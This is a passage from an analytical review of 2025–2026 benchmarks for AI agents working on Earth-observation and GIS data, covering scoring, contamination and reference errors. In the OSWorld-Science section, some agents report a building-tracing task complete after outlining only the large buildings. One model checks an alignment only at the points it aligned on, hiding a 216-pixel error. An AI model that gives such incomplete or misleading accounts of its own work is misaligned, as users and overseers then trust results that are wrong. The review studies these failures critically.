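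| Model | Right | Wrong | No usable result | Right, among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40.0% | 15.7% | 44.3% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 9.6% | 53.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 33.1% | 12.0% | 54.9% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.6% | 5.9% | 83.5% | 64% |

Most of the lost marks came from code that produced no answer. Models often used plausible but nonexistent dataset names, such as `LANDSAT/LC08/C02/SR` instead of `LANDSAT/LC08/C02/T1_L2`. Others searched for images on dates that had none. Claude 4.5 Sonnet once reported a sea temperature of 1,723.29 °C because it did not apply the dataset's scale factor of 0.01.

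When agents could read the error messages and try again, three of the models reached around 60%. Kao and colleagues call this only marginally above chance, since random guessing would get half of the questions right. The comparison is a bit harsh, because guessing always produces an answer, while an agent gets no credit when its code fails.

The references may also contain errors. In one printed example, the question is about nitrogen oxide concentrations from 2019 to 2020, but the supporting sentence is about methane.

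*AutoGEEval* (2025) evaluates Earth Engine code with 1,325 unit tests, each for a single operation. These can show which functions a model misuses, but not whether it would choose the right satellite for Naivasha.

### Remembering the article

In October 2026, Slonim and colleagues reran both code benchmarks with newer Gemini models. They let the models answer in any way instead of requiring code.

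| What the model could use | Cloud-Based Geospatial Benchmark | UnivEARTH (140 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13–14% | 87–94% |
| Web search, maps and offline code | 14–20% | 97–98% |
| Google's geospatial tools, including Earth Engine | 85–88% | 98–99% |

Gemini could answer nearly all of UnivEARTH's questions without satellite data. Slonim and colleagues conclude that models now answer from the published articles, and that the benchmark no longer distinguishes systems. General knowledge probably helps too, since one could easily guess that a Kenyan town grew between 1986 and 2000.

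The rise from 33% to 94% is weak evidence of progress in analysing satellite data, because Kao and colleagues gave no credit for a right answer without working code, while Slonim and colleagues did. Slonim and colleagues' full agent, which plans its work before it starts, scored lower on UnivEARTH than the same model with a search engine (89.5% against 96.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro), possibly because its instructions discourage web search when a proper data source exists.

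Accuracy on the numerical questions depended almost entirely on access to the data. A model may have learned in training that a forest shrank, but it is unlikely to have learned by how many hectares. The 85–88% is also progress on the 71% of 2025, though the conditions differ. Slonim and colleagues allowed one attempt per question, while the original test allowed up to three. They also left out the question with the binary search because it would have exceeded their time limit. Each of the remaining 44 questions is worth 2.3 percentage points, so differences of that size or smaller are not meaningful.

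They also had to update four of the reference answers. Reprocessing had changed Sentinel-2 images since 2025, and somebody had redrawn the boundary of a protected area. The old answers were right when Cardille and colleagues wrote them, but an agent that did everything correctly in 2026 would have failed those four questions. GeoBenchX avoids this problem by storing copies of its data, but its archive is much smaller as a result.

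### Earth-Bench and ThinkGeo in 2026

Researchers working on Earth-Bench have since mostly tried to improve the system around the language model. With all 104 tools, *OpenEarth-Agent* gave clearly more accurate answers than the original Earth-Agent.

*RSMeM* (2026) adds a memory that turns the agent's errors from earlier runs into rules. Before each new task, the agent looks up general guidance for that type of task and notes on similar failures. Feng and colleagues' error counts suggest why this might work. In the three open models they examined, nearly 60% of the errors were invented tools, invented files or a failure to stop, and a short written rule could prevent many of these. But if the remembered errors come from Earth-Bench's test tasks, the results are hard to compare with earlier ones, because the original models didn't get that practice.

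*RSure-Agent* (2026) addresses tool calls that are correct but return wrong results. Its agent checks what a tool returns before using it, and may make up to three further calls to do this. For instance, if a detector reports 12 planes, the agent could run a second tool on the same image before passing the number on. Experiments on Earth-Bench and ThinkGeo compare the agent with a version that has the same model, tools and limit on calls but skips the checks. This is a sound test of whether checking helps, since any gain can't come from a stronger model.

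Some tools return different results each time, which makes it hard to repeat a test. *Bridging Perception and Action* (2026) therefore keeps only the 387 ThinkGeo tasks on which the tools behave predictably. It uses 330 of them to train a planner and the other 57 for testing, so a single task changes the score by almost two points. The result isn't comparable with scores on all of ThinkGeo.

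## Environments where the agent must find its own images, 2026

ThinkGeo and Earth-Bench let an agent choose its tools but give it little choice of evidence. ThinkGeo supplies the images with the question, and Earth-Bench supplies a folder of them. An analyst who couldn't answer from one image would look at the surrounding area, fetch an older image of the same place, or switch to radar if clouds blocked the view. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EO-Gym*, argue that EO analysis is largely this search for evidence, and that most benchmarks leave it out. Dev and Garg, in *When Vision Needs a Second Look*, similarly criticize VLMs that answer in one pass, because they can't go back to inspect a detail or verify a guess.

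The criticism is a little too broad, because agents in GeoLLM-Engine load an archive and filter it by place and date, and those in UnivEARTH have to find images on Earth Engine. Ma, Li and colleagues leave both benchmarks out of their table of earlier agent benchmarks. But a test that relies on Earth Engine can change whenever Google reprocesses the images, which is how four reference answers in the Cloud-Based Geospatial Benchmark changed. EO-Gym, released in May 2026, keeps its whole archive on the user's computer, so the same call always retrieves the same image.

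### What an agent can fetch

The archive has about 51,000 multispectral scenes, 21,000 colour images and 2,200 radar images. They are stored as more than 660,000 files, indexed by location, date and sensor. There are so many files because about 638,000 of them are single bands of Landsat and Sentinel-2 scenes.

EO-Gym has 35 tools, and 15 of them fetch evidence:

- **Space:** seven tools crop an image, zoom out, or move the view up, down, left or right.
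- **Time:** six tools list the images of a place or get the next or previous one.
- **Sensor:** two tools swap an optical image for a radar image of the same place, or the reverse.

The other 20 analyse what the agent has found, for instance by detecting objects, outlining buildings or computing a vegetation index.

An agent in EO-Gym can rarely combine these moves, because each image source supports different ones. The multispectral scenes come from Google Earth Engine, and the colour and radar images come from eight public datasets. An agent can pan across images from one source, go back in time in another and switch to radar in a third. With images from DOTA or DIOR, it can only crop the picture it already has. So EO-Gym apparently can't test how an agent chooses between an earlier optical image and a radar image from the same week when cloud covers a harbour.

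### Has the town grown?

One question gives the agent a folder of Sentinel-2 bands from 28 July 2020 and asks how the urban area changed between the previous image and this one. The agent has to fetch the previous image itself. With EO-Gym's tools, a solution could look like this:

1. `get_multispectral_list` returns the dates on which the archive has images of the place.
2. `get_previous_multispectral` returns the last set of bands from before 28 July.
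3. `compute_ndbi_by_multispectral` computes an index of built-up land for the earlier date.
4. The agent calls the same tool for 28 July.
5. It compares the two averages and answers that the urban area expanded, shrank or stayed the same.

The index works like NDVI but with other bands:

NDBI = (shortwave infrared − near-infrared) / (shortwave infrared + near-infrared).

It is higher for buildings than for healthy plants. If the average rises from 0.05 to 0.08, the agent still has to decide whether this is growth, because the question doesn't specify how large a change counts.

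The multispectral images in these sequences are typically 55 days apart. Few towns grow noticeably in that time, but a dry month can raise the index by thinning the vegetation. Because the source data have no labels for urban growth, the reference answer comes from calculations that GPT-4.1 made with the same tools, so an agent could be marked wrong even if it correctly judged whether the town grew.

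In another example, the agent starts with a 256-by-256-pixel crop and has to count the complete road intersections. The edge of the crop cuts through something that may be a junction, so the agent needs to pan to find out. However, the question includes a hint to move the view and check objects at the edge, so the agent doesn't need to notice on its own that it lacks information.

### How the items were made and scored

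GPT-4.1 wrote about 15,000 multiple-choice questions from the datasets' labels and then tried to solve them in the environment. It had up to 50 calls and got feedback from GPT-5.1, which checked whether the evidence supported the answer. It reached a valid solution for about 62% of the questions. Ma, Li and colleagues then removed the answer options so that models couldn't answer by elimination. Human reviewers kept 1,436 of 1,650 candidates for the test. Another 7,642 trajectories, checked only by language models, became training data.

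As in GeoLLM-Engine, this process keeps only tasks that one model, here GPT-4.1, could solve. Even so, GPT-4.1 solved only 64% of the test items within three attempts when it didn't have the options and the feedback.

The test covered ten general VLMs and allowed at most 15 tool calls per attempt. An answer given without using a tool counted as a failure. This rule mostly hurt the two "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which skipped the tools in about a third of their attempts.

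GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each final answer meant the same as the reference. On a sample of 600 answers, it agreed with people 92.3% of the time, but wrongly rejected 20 answers and wrongly accepted 26. Another judge could have changed the results a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 150 of the 600 answers, while people accepted 283.

Ma, Li and colleagues excluded all remote-sensing chat models, including EarthGPT, because they lack native function calling. These models were trained on captions, boxes and short answers, not on writing tool calls in a structured form that a program can run. The exclusion doesn't prove that they can't plan, since someone could ask them to write their calls as ordinary text.

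### Three attempts at each question

The main score is Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts at an item and *c* of them are right, the estimate for that item is

Pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* are all wrong. Suppose a model is right once in three attempts. Then Pass@1 is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, Pass@2 is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and Pass@3 is 1. The benchmark averages these values over all items.

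In the main test *n* is 3, so Pass@3 is the share of items that a model got right at least once. This measure is generous, since a user with three different answers wouldn't know which to believe. Pass@1 is closer to what a user would experience.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass@3, visual understanding | Pass@3, temporal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
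| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| EO-Gym-4B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

EO-Gym-4B is Qwen3-VL-4B trained further on trajectories from the environment. The others are general models from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do.

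### Good at looking, bad at fetching

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 have the same overall score, but Gemini leads by 21 points on visual understanding and GPT-5.1 leads by 16 on temporal tasks. Both gaps are well outside the margins of error. The visual understanding questions cover topics such as scene type and object colour, much like the older question-answering datasets. Someone who chose between the two models by their visual understanding scores would pick Gemini, which is weaker at comparing images over time.

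Ten general models are too few to settle whether the two skills are related. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.25 across all ten, but about +0.4 without GPT-5.1. The visual items also don't test sight alone, because the agent has to use tools for them too, and some of those tools are vision models that describe the picture.

Scores also vary with the number of calls in the reference solution. GPT-4.1 had a Pass@3 of 0.77 on items with one call, 0.75 with two, 0.49 with three and 0.52 with four or more. Because the score doesn't keep falling after three calls, the drop more likely reflects a change in the kind of task than length alone.

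Ma, Li and colleagues also tried a detailed prompt with advice such as removing duplicate detections before counting. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 0.52 to 0.70 on the longest items, which needed four or more calls.

### What the trained model learned

Training raised the Pass@3 of the 4-billion-parameter model from 0.49 to 0.74, higher than any of the general models scored. The largest gain, from 0.29 to 0.69, was on temporal tasks. Ma, Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned how to gather evidence.

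It surely learned some of that, but I expect much of the gain comes from learning this benchmark's conventions, such as which index to compute and how small a change counts as "stable".

 Three results point that way:

- With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.1 reached 0.70 and the trained model 0.69, so written advice made up for the missing training.
- On the multispectral items, the trained model scored 0.65 and GPT-5.1 only 0.38. But 90% of the test locations for these items are within a kilometre of a training location.
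- A version trained only on time series of colour images improved from 0.09 to just 0.21 on multispectral ones. It had far fewer training examples, which probably explains part of the difference.

GPT-5.1's mistakes on the multispectral items were also very consistent. It got 33% right on the first attempt and had a Pass@3 of 0.38, whereas independent attempts at that rate would give about 0.70. A model that repeats a wrong answer may be making the same mistake each time, or it may be applying a different but defensible definition of change.

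Another experiment renamed the tools, and the trained model's scores hardly changed. This rules out the crudest kind of memorisation, but the test was mild because it replaced only the first word of each name (`get` became `access`, for instance).

### Perfect tools and noisy ones

An agent that miscounts buildings may have planned badly or received bad data from a detector. EO-Gym has two modes that can separate these causes. In verified mode, the object-detection tools return boxes that people have checked, much like the simulated perfect detector in Geo-ToolQA. In unverified mode, they return the real detectors' output.

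On one disaster question, the agent used the raw detector to count 35 buildings before the event and 6 after it, and concluded that 83% were damaged. The verified tools returned 61 and 58, which put the damage between 0 and 25%. The raw detector had missed most of the buildings in the second image, and the agent counted the undetected buildings as damaged.

Over the whole test, the difference in correct answers was surprisingly small:

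| Model | Pass@1, verified | Pass@1, unverified | All reference tools used, verified | All reference tools used, unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 57% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 51% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 64% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.53 | 70% | 43% |
| EO-Gym-4B | 0.65 | 0.61 | 76% | 46% |

After the switch, Pass@1 fell by 1.2 points on average, and two models improved. But the switch leaves a large part of the test unchanged, because the radar tools always return verified results and questions about spectral indices don't need a detector. The small drop therefore doesn't show that perception hardly matters.

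The verified and unverified runs also gave agents different tool lists. In the verified runs, agents saw only the tools relevant to the task, while in the unverified runs they saw all 35. Ma, Li and colleagues interpret the drop in the last column as worse tool use, but a longer list also offers more valid alternatives to the reference tools, and agents lose credit for using them. Running the raw detectors with the short list would have separated the effect of the detectors from that of the longer list.

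### With the evidence and without it

*OpenEarthAgent* (Shabbir, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer comparison by testing models in two ways on a benchmark of 1,169 items covering satellite images, radar, spectral indices and map data. In the step-by-step test, the model is given the recorded tool calls and results up to each point and proposes the next call, then answers from the complete record at the end. In the end-to-end test, it works alone with live tools.

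| Model | Right answers from the recorded evidence | Right answers working alone |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 89.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 87.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 39.2% |
| OpenEarthAgent | 83.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.3% | 13.7% |

The second column leaves out tasks whose result is an image. OpenEarthAgent is Qwen3-4B after training on this kind of task. The two are about equally accurate when given the evidence, but OpenEarthAgent is right more than three times as often when they have to gather it themselves. o4-mini was the best model with the recorded evidence but was behind GPT-5 and GPT-4o when working alone, so a benchmark that supplies the evidence would have missed both differences.

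Planning accounts for only part of the gap, since live tools make mistakes that the recorded results don't contain. Answering from a complete record can also be very easy if the last tool result contains the number.

The training data consist of 14,538 recorded trajectories. Before using one, Shabbir and colleagues replayed it, running every call again to confirm that the arguments were valid and the whole chain worked. A replay can show that a trajectory runs, though not that it is a sensible way to answer the question. The model then learned to reproduce the recorded calls by minimising

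*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(*s*ᵢₜ | request, inputs, earlier calls and results),

where *N* is the number of trajectories and *s*ᵢₜ is call *t* in trajectory *i*. The loss is small when the model gives each recorded call a high probability. The tool results are part of the input, but the model doesn't learn to predict them, since in real use the tools supply them.

Adding 15 worked examples to the prompt raised the untrained Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 13.7% to 33.1%, about 60% of the gain from training. Training on only the shorter trajectories gave 43.4%, so the longer ones added just two points. The trained model still depended on good documentation. When the prompt contained only minimal descriptions of the tools, its accuracy was 8.4%.

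### Agents that write their own tools

*OpenEarth-Agent*, an unrelated project despite the name, drops the fixed list of tools. Its agent inspects the data, plans the work, writes code for each step and checks the result. The paper also introduces OpenEarth-Bench, which has 596 tasks from seven areas, including farming, cities, soil and snow. Experts defined the tasks and corrected reference code that a language model had drafted. The benchmark supplies a few pretrained models, and the agent must write everything else.

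Each task has three stages. The agent obtains and prepares the data, extracts something from them (such as the extent of water), and analyses the result, for example as a trend over time. *OpenEarth-Agent* reports accuracy for each stage on its own and within a full run, where mistakes carry over:

| Stage | GPT-5, stage alone | GPT-5, full run | Qwen3-Max, stage alone | Qwen3-Max, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
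| Data preparation | 85.4% | 82.4% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Feature extraction | 85.3% | 74.8% | 73.8% | 56.4% |
| Analysis | 76.7% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 39.3% |

Errors in the earlier stages lower GPT-5's analysis score by 18 points. If successes in the three stages were independent, it would complete all three 56% of the time (0.854 × 0.853 × 0.767), close to the actual 58.7%. For Qwen3-Max, the prediction is 32% and the actual figure is 39.3%. The formula underestimates both results, as it did for APIFlow-Bench, but by much less.

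In *OpenEarth-Agent*, checking results mattered more than planning. GPT-5's accuracy on the final analysis fell from 58.7% to 34.7% without the checking component, and to 50.7% without the planning components. Extra reflection had made Llama 3.3 much worse in the GeoLLM-Engine environment, but the checker in *OpenEarth-Agent* has more information to work with, because it gets error messages from code that has run and applies rules such as the possible range of an index.

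The checker scores the first stage by comparing the agent's data source, place and dates with the reference, so an agent that chose a different but equally suitable satellite might fail.

*Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* treats choosing a dataset as a task of its own. For its benchmark, GPT-5.4 wrote each query from the abstract of a scientific publication, and the correct answers are the datasets that NASA's records link to that publication. The labels therefore come from real research rather than from a language model, but they record what one team used, and other datasets may have worked as well.

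### Back to a screen

None of these environments has a screen for the agent to operate. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly succeed GeoLLM-Engine in combining a live web map with a large image archive, but some newer benchmarks use desktop mapping programs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists one, ProSoftArena, which has tasks in the commercial program ArcGIS.

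*OSWorld-Science* (2026), published in September, includes six remote-sensing tasks in QGIS. At each step, the agent gets a screenshot and writes code that moves the mouse or presses keys. After at most 100 steps, a program inspects the agent's files and the final state of the application. Eleven models tried each task once, and 13 of the 66 runs succeeded.

| Task | Successful runs out of 11 |
|---|---|
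| Compute the average vegetation index by zone | 7 |
| Mark every aircraft | 4 |
| Trace road centre lines | 2 |
| Align a radar image with an optical one | 0 |
| Trace building outlines | 0 |
| Grade damage to buildings | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did best, with three successes each. Each model ran each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

In 18 of the 53 failed runs, the clicks missed their targets because the model didn't use the screen coordinates given in the instructions. All of these runs came from four models, so their scores reveal very little about whether they could analyze satellite images. A benchmark where agents call tools by name avoids this problem, but it can't test whether an agent could operate the software that analysts use.

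In 11 of the 13 successful runs, the agent avoided the interface and computed the result with a script, in the QGIS Python console or a terminal. GPT-6 Astra drew the whole road network with one script in four steps, while Claude Opus 5 needed 88 steps for a slightly worse result.

Other agents stopped too soon. The scene for tracing buildings has 4 large buildings and 8 small sheds, and most of the agents that submitted outlines traced mainly the large buildings and reported the task complete. On the alignment task, Claude Fable 5.1 checked its work and found an average error of about 2.8 pixels, but it measured the error at the same four points it had used to align the images. At 104 other points, the error was 216 pixels.

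## Scoring the numbers and files an agent produces, 2026

OSWorld-Science revealed the 216-pixel error because a program measured the aligned image instead of relying on the agent's report. Three other benchmarks from 2026 check results in a similar way, mostly for work in a geographic information system (GIS), software for storing, combining and mapping spatial data.

In *GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, April 2026), a VLM compares the agent's finished map with a reference map. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026) scores numbers by whether they fall within a tolerance. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) matches whole output files against reference files.

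| Benchmark | Tasks | Tools | Average reference solution | What counts as a good result | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoAgentBench | 53 | 117 | 7 calls | A map that looks like the reference | 79 out of 100 |
| TerraBench | 403 | 77 | About 60 steps | Numbers within a tolerance | 22.9% of answers |
| GISAgentBench | 349 | 128 | 12 calls | A file that matches the reference | 32.7% of tasks |

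Only 45 of GISAgentBench's tasks are about imagery. Most of the others deal with addresses, land parcels, parks or terrain, but they use many of the operations that an Earth-observation analysis needs, such as converting between coordinate reference systems and averaging pixels within a boundary.

### Judging a map by its picture

Yu and colleagues adapted 40 tasks from an earlier benchmark, GeoAnalystBench, and added 13 from a textbook. One task is to map the hottest parts of a city. The reference solution estimates temperatures between the measuring points, averages them for each census block, selects the high-risk blocks and draws them on a map. The tools actually run, so an agent that makes a mistake gets a short error message and can try again.

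The exact-match trajectory scores of 2025 penalised agents for retrying a failed call. Yu and colleagues instead score the parameters of the last attempt. For each call in the reference solution, a program finds the agent's final call to the same tool at that stage of the work and checks whether its parameters are equivalent. The score is the share of reference calls that pass. If an agent first names a column that doesn't exist, gets an error and then names the right one, it receives full credit for that call. The program also accepts different names for intermediate files and ignores details such as map titles. But an agent that uses different tools still loses marks, even if its method is valid.

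GPT-4o scores the map itself from 0 to 100 for data accuracy and style, based on the task and a picture of the two maps side by side. Yu and colleagues tested seven models in four ways. The "fixed plan" agents wrote the whole plan in advance and couldn't change it. The agents in the last column also started with a plan but worked through each step in a ReAct loop.

| Model | Tool calls without explicit reasoning | ReAct | Fixed plan | Plan, then ReAct |
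|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.6 | 78.1 | 1.9 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 65.1 | 3.8 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3 | 64.3 | 3.7 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 55.6 | 3.7 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.8 | 36.9 | 3.9 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 10.1 |

(The paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its result tables have "Claude 3.5" and "Gemini-1.5", so the versions are uncertain.)

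The fixed-plan results show that a good plan can still lead to poor maps. GPT-4o chose its tools slightly better with a fixed plan than with ReAct, and it matched more of the reference's opening calls exactly (58%, against less than 50%). But its maps scored 3.7, against 55.6 with ReAct, because a single unexpected file path or CRS could ruin every later step. A benchmark that scored only the choice and order of tools would have given the fixed plan a higher score.

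Yu and colleagues conclude that planning followed by ReAct clearly beats the other methods. On map scores, this holds for only four of the seven models, while the other three made their best maps without explicit reasoning.

A map can also look right when its numbers are wrong. If an agent maps population density per square mile instead of per square kilometre, every value is about 2.6 times too high. But if the colours run from the lowest value to the highest, only the legend changes. GPT-4o scored each pair of maps three times, which measures its consistency but not its accuracy. Yu and colleagues don't compare its scores with human ratings.

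### Numbers within a tolerance

TerraBench requires numbers in a fixed format. Its tasks combine satellite images with weather records, map data and simulators of processes such as crop growth and road traffic. In some tasks, the agent has to reconstruct a figure from a scientific paper or report using public data. Nguyen and colleagues started with 792 candidate questions and kept 403, which took about 117 person-days of expert work.

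Two careful analysts may get slightly different numbers, for instance because they use different grids, so every number has a tolerance. If *y* is the true value and *ŷ* the agent's answer, the tolerance λ and the normalised error *n* are

λ = max(τ_abs, τ_rel × |*y*|, *f*)

*n* = |*ŷ* − *y*| / λ.

Here τ_abs is a fixed allowance in the units of the answer, τ_rel is an allowance in proportion to the true value, and *f* is a minimum that can differ from one number to the next. There are two scores. Hit@tol is 1 if *n* is at most 1, and 0 otherwise. NumScore is also 1 if *n* is at most 1, but above that it gives partial credit:

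NumScore = 2^(−(*n* − 1)).

Suppose a city centre is 4.0 °C warmer than the surrounding countryside, and the allowances are 0.1 °C and 5%, with a smaller *f*. Since 5% of 4.0 is 0.2, the tolerance is 0.2 °C. If an agent answers 4.5, it is off by 0.5 °C, so *n* = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. It gets no hit and a NumScore of 2^(−1.5), or about 0.35. An answer of 4.2 would get full marks on both scores, and 5.0 would get a NumScore of about 0.06.

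Many tasks ask for several numbers, and the scores are averages over them. A missing number counts as zero.

This avoids the arbitrary cut-offs of Cardille and colleagues' rounding rule. A program does the scoring, but people still have to use some judgement in choosing each tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues had annotators check that the tolerances were scientifically reasonable. In an audit of 50 candidate tasks, with valid tolerances among the criteria, two annotators agreed on whether to accept the task in 44 cases.

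### Better tool use, similar answers

Nguyen and colleagues also score how agents work, by comparing their tool calls with a reference trajectory:

ToolUseScore is a weighted average of six components. Tool choice counts for 30%, arguments for 20%, tool categories, order and valid calls for 15% each, and successful calls for 5%.

They tested six commercial models and about a dozen open ones. These are the commercial models and the two best open ones:

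| Model | ToolUseScore | NumScore | Hit@tol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 | 28.4 | 22.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 21.2 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 41.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 40.0 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.2 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on all three scores, with 59.2 for tool use but only 22.9 for answers within tolerance. The size of that gap means little in itself, because ToolUseScore adds up several kinds of partial credit rather than measuring the share of work done correctly. About 16 of Sonnet's 59 points come from making valid calls that ran without errors.

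Differences between models are better evidence that the two scores measure different things. GPT-5.5 was three points behind Claude Haiku 4.5 on tool use but almost six points ahead on answers. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly on both scores, but each difference is more than twice its standard error, so the reversal is probably real. Sonnet led GPT-5.5 by 14 points on tool use, but its two-point lead on answers could easily be chance.

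Across individual runs, the correlation with NumScore was 0.36 for tool choice and only 0.19 for arguments. The low figure for arguments seems odd, since a wrong date or region usually ruins the result. It may be partly because the argument score covers only the calls a program could pair with a reference call. GPT-5.4, for example, had the highest argument score but matched less than a quarter of the reference's steps.

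The process scores still help identify which runs got their numbers right. Given a run with every number right and another with at least one wrong, a simple formula based on these scores would rank the correct run higher about 80% of the time. Some of that accuracy probably comes from telling strong models from very weak ones.

Low answer scores don't always mean bad analysis. The answer was missing or badly formed in 85% of the tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed and 77% of those that Qwen3.5-35B failed. The answer format is strict and even requires the model to repeat the tolerance settings for each number. A model that worked out the right temperature but formatted it wrongly would score zero.

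Sonnet's failures more often involved wrong numbers. It chose a wrong tool in 27.5% of its failed tasks but gave a number outside the tolerance in 84.6% of them. The paper's abstract states that more than 84% of all numerical answers were outside the tolerance, which can't be true of Sonnet if 22.9% of its answers were within it.

### Matching a whole file

A typical imagery task in GISAgentBench is to compute the average NDVI of each municipality from aerial images. The agent must produce a file with one row per municipality. The task specifies the columns, the CRS and other properties of the file, and a program checks all of them.

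The tasks are based on questions GIS analysts asked on a public forum, GIS Stack Exchange. Pothuri and colleagues started with about 110,000 threads and cut them to about 2,000 using keyword rules and two rounds of screening by GPT-5-mini. They then moved these problems to new data from six regions in the United States and the Netherlands, so that an agent can't copy the result from a forum answer it saw in training. After removing duplicates, very short tasks and tasks without a working reference solution, they had 349. All the agents use the same 128 functions, and the reference solutions use only those.

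GISAgentBench's strict score counts a task as solved only if the file has the right structure and every value is within 0.01% of the reference, plus a tiny absolute allowance. In the temperature example, an answer of 4.1 would be well within TerraBench's tolerance, but GISAgentBench would accept only answers within about 0.0004 of 4.0. A second score, between 0 and 1, measures how close the file is to the reference, and a missing file gets 0.

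| Model | Solved, all 349 tasks | Solved, 45 imagery tasks | Closeness, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7% | 37.8% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5% | 33.3% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 20.0% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8% | 15.6% | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.3% | 13.3% | 0.38 |

Each model tried each task once, in July 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, so 32.7% may not be the limit of what agents can do now.

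Pothuri and colleagues are generous in writing that most models' outputs were close to the reference. If solved tasks have a closeness of 1, Gemini's failed runs averaged about 0.50, or (0.663 − 0.327)/(1 − 0.327), and GPT-OSS-120B's about 0.29. These averages include both near misses and files that scored zero.

The parts that agents produced were often good. The models' files contained 83% to 89% of the reference rows, and the numbers in those rows had an average closeness of 0.86 to 0.90. But a task fails if one column is wrong or a few rows are missing. Terrain tasks had the second-lowest success rate and the highest closeness, because agents often completed the long series of steps but ended up just outside the tolerance.

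Most failed runs also gave little sign that anything was wrong. Only 3% to 12% of tool calls returned an error, depending on the model. Pothuri and colleagues labelled notes on 1,381 failed runs and found that 28% lacked a necessary operation and 18% had operations in the wrong order, while only 8% had a wrong parameter or formula. In 10% of the runs, the agent never wrote the required file.

As in TerraBench, agents did better on the process than on the result. They carried out 68% to 83% of the required kinds of operation but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks. The correlation between the two measures is about 0.98 across the six models but only 0.42 across individual runs. Checking the steps may therefore be enough to rank models but not to tell whether a particular file is right.

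Some of that agreement also comes from the scoring method. If a model solved a task without one of the reference's operations, Pothuri and colleagues removed that operation from the list of requirements, which raises the process scores of successful runs. They did this for 156 of the 349 tasks. This treats alternative solutions fairly, and it shows how often a single reference trajectory contains steps that an agent doesn't need.

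### References written by Claude Fable 5

A strict file comparison is reliable only if the reference file is correct. Claude Fable 5, which was not among the tested models, wrote GISAgentBench's reference solutions. It had direct access to the data and could write any Python code to work out the correct result. It then had to write the solution with the same 128 functions that the agents use, and running that solution produced the reference file.

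The Python cross-check can catch a function that behaves unexpectedly, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the task, because the same model wrote both versions and may have misread the request both times. Three GIS experts, all co-authors, therefore traced every reference solution step by step and looked at the intermediate results and final maps.

They found errors that had passed the automatic checks. Some solutions used a column that an earlier step had never created, which filled the reference with zeros. Others computed a slope or an area from coordinates in degrees. The team removed tasks that turned out to be ambiguous.

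This is a much better safeguard than GeoLLM-Engine's, which required nine of ten GPT-4 attempts to agree and had no human check. Leaving Fable 5 out of the test also prevents it from being scored against its own tendencies. Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the same developer and might share some of those tendencies, but it finished behind Gemini, so any advantage was not enough to put it first.

The main weakness is that the experts reviewed finished solutions instead of solving the tasks themselves. A reviewer who sees a sensible solution may not think of another reading of the request. GISAgentBench's tasks are much more specific than the open-ended ones on which Slonim and colleagues' experts disagreed, so disagreement should be rarer. Pothuri and colleagues don't measure it, but another expert could solve a random sample of the tasks without seeing the references to estimate how often experts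 disagree.

The tasks that every model failed would be the best place to start. Pothuri and colleagues labelled 190 failed runs as belonging to such tasks, which would be about 32 tasks if each has a note from all six models. They say this pattern suggests a problem with the task rather than the agent.

TerraBench's reference answers also came from AI agents working under human review. Nguyen and colleagues describe these agents only as "frontier-capable", so it isn't clear whether any of the tested models helped write the answers.

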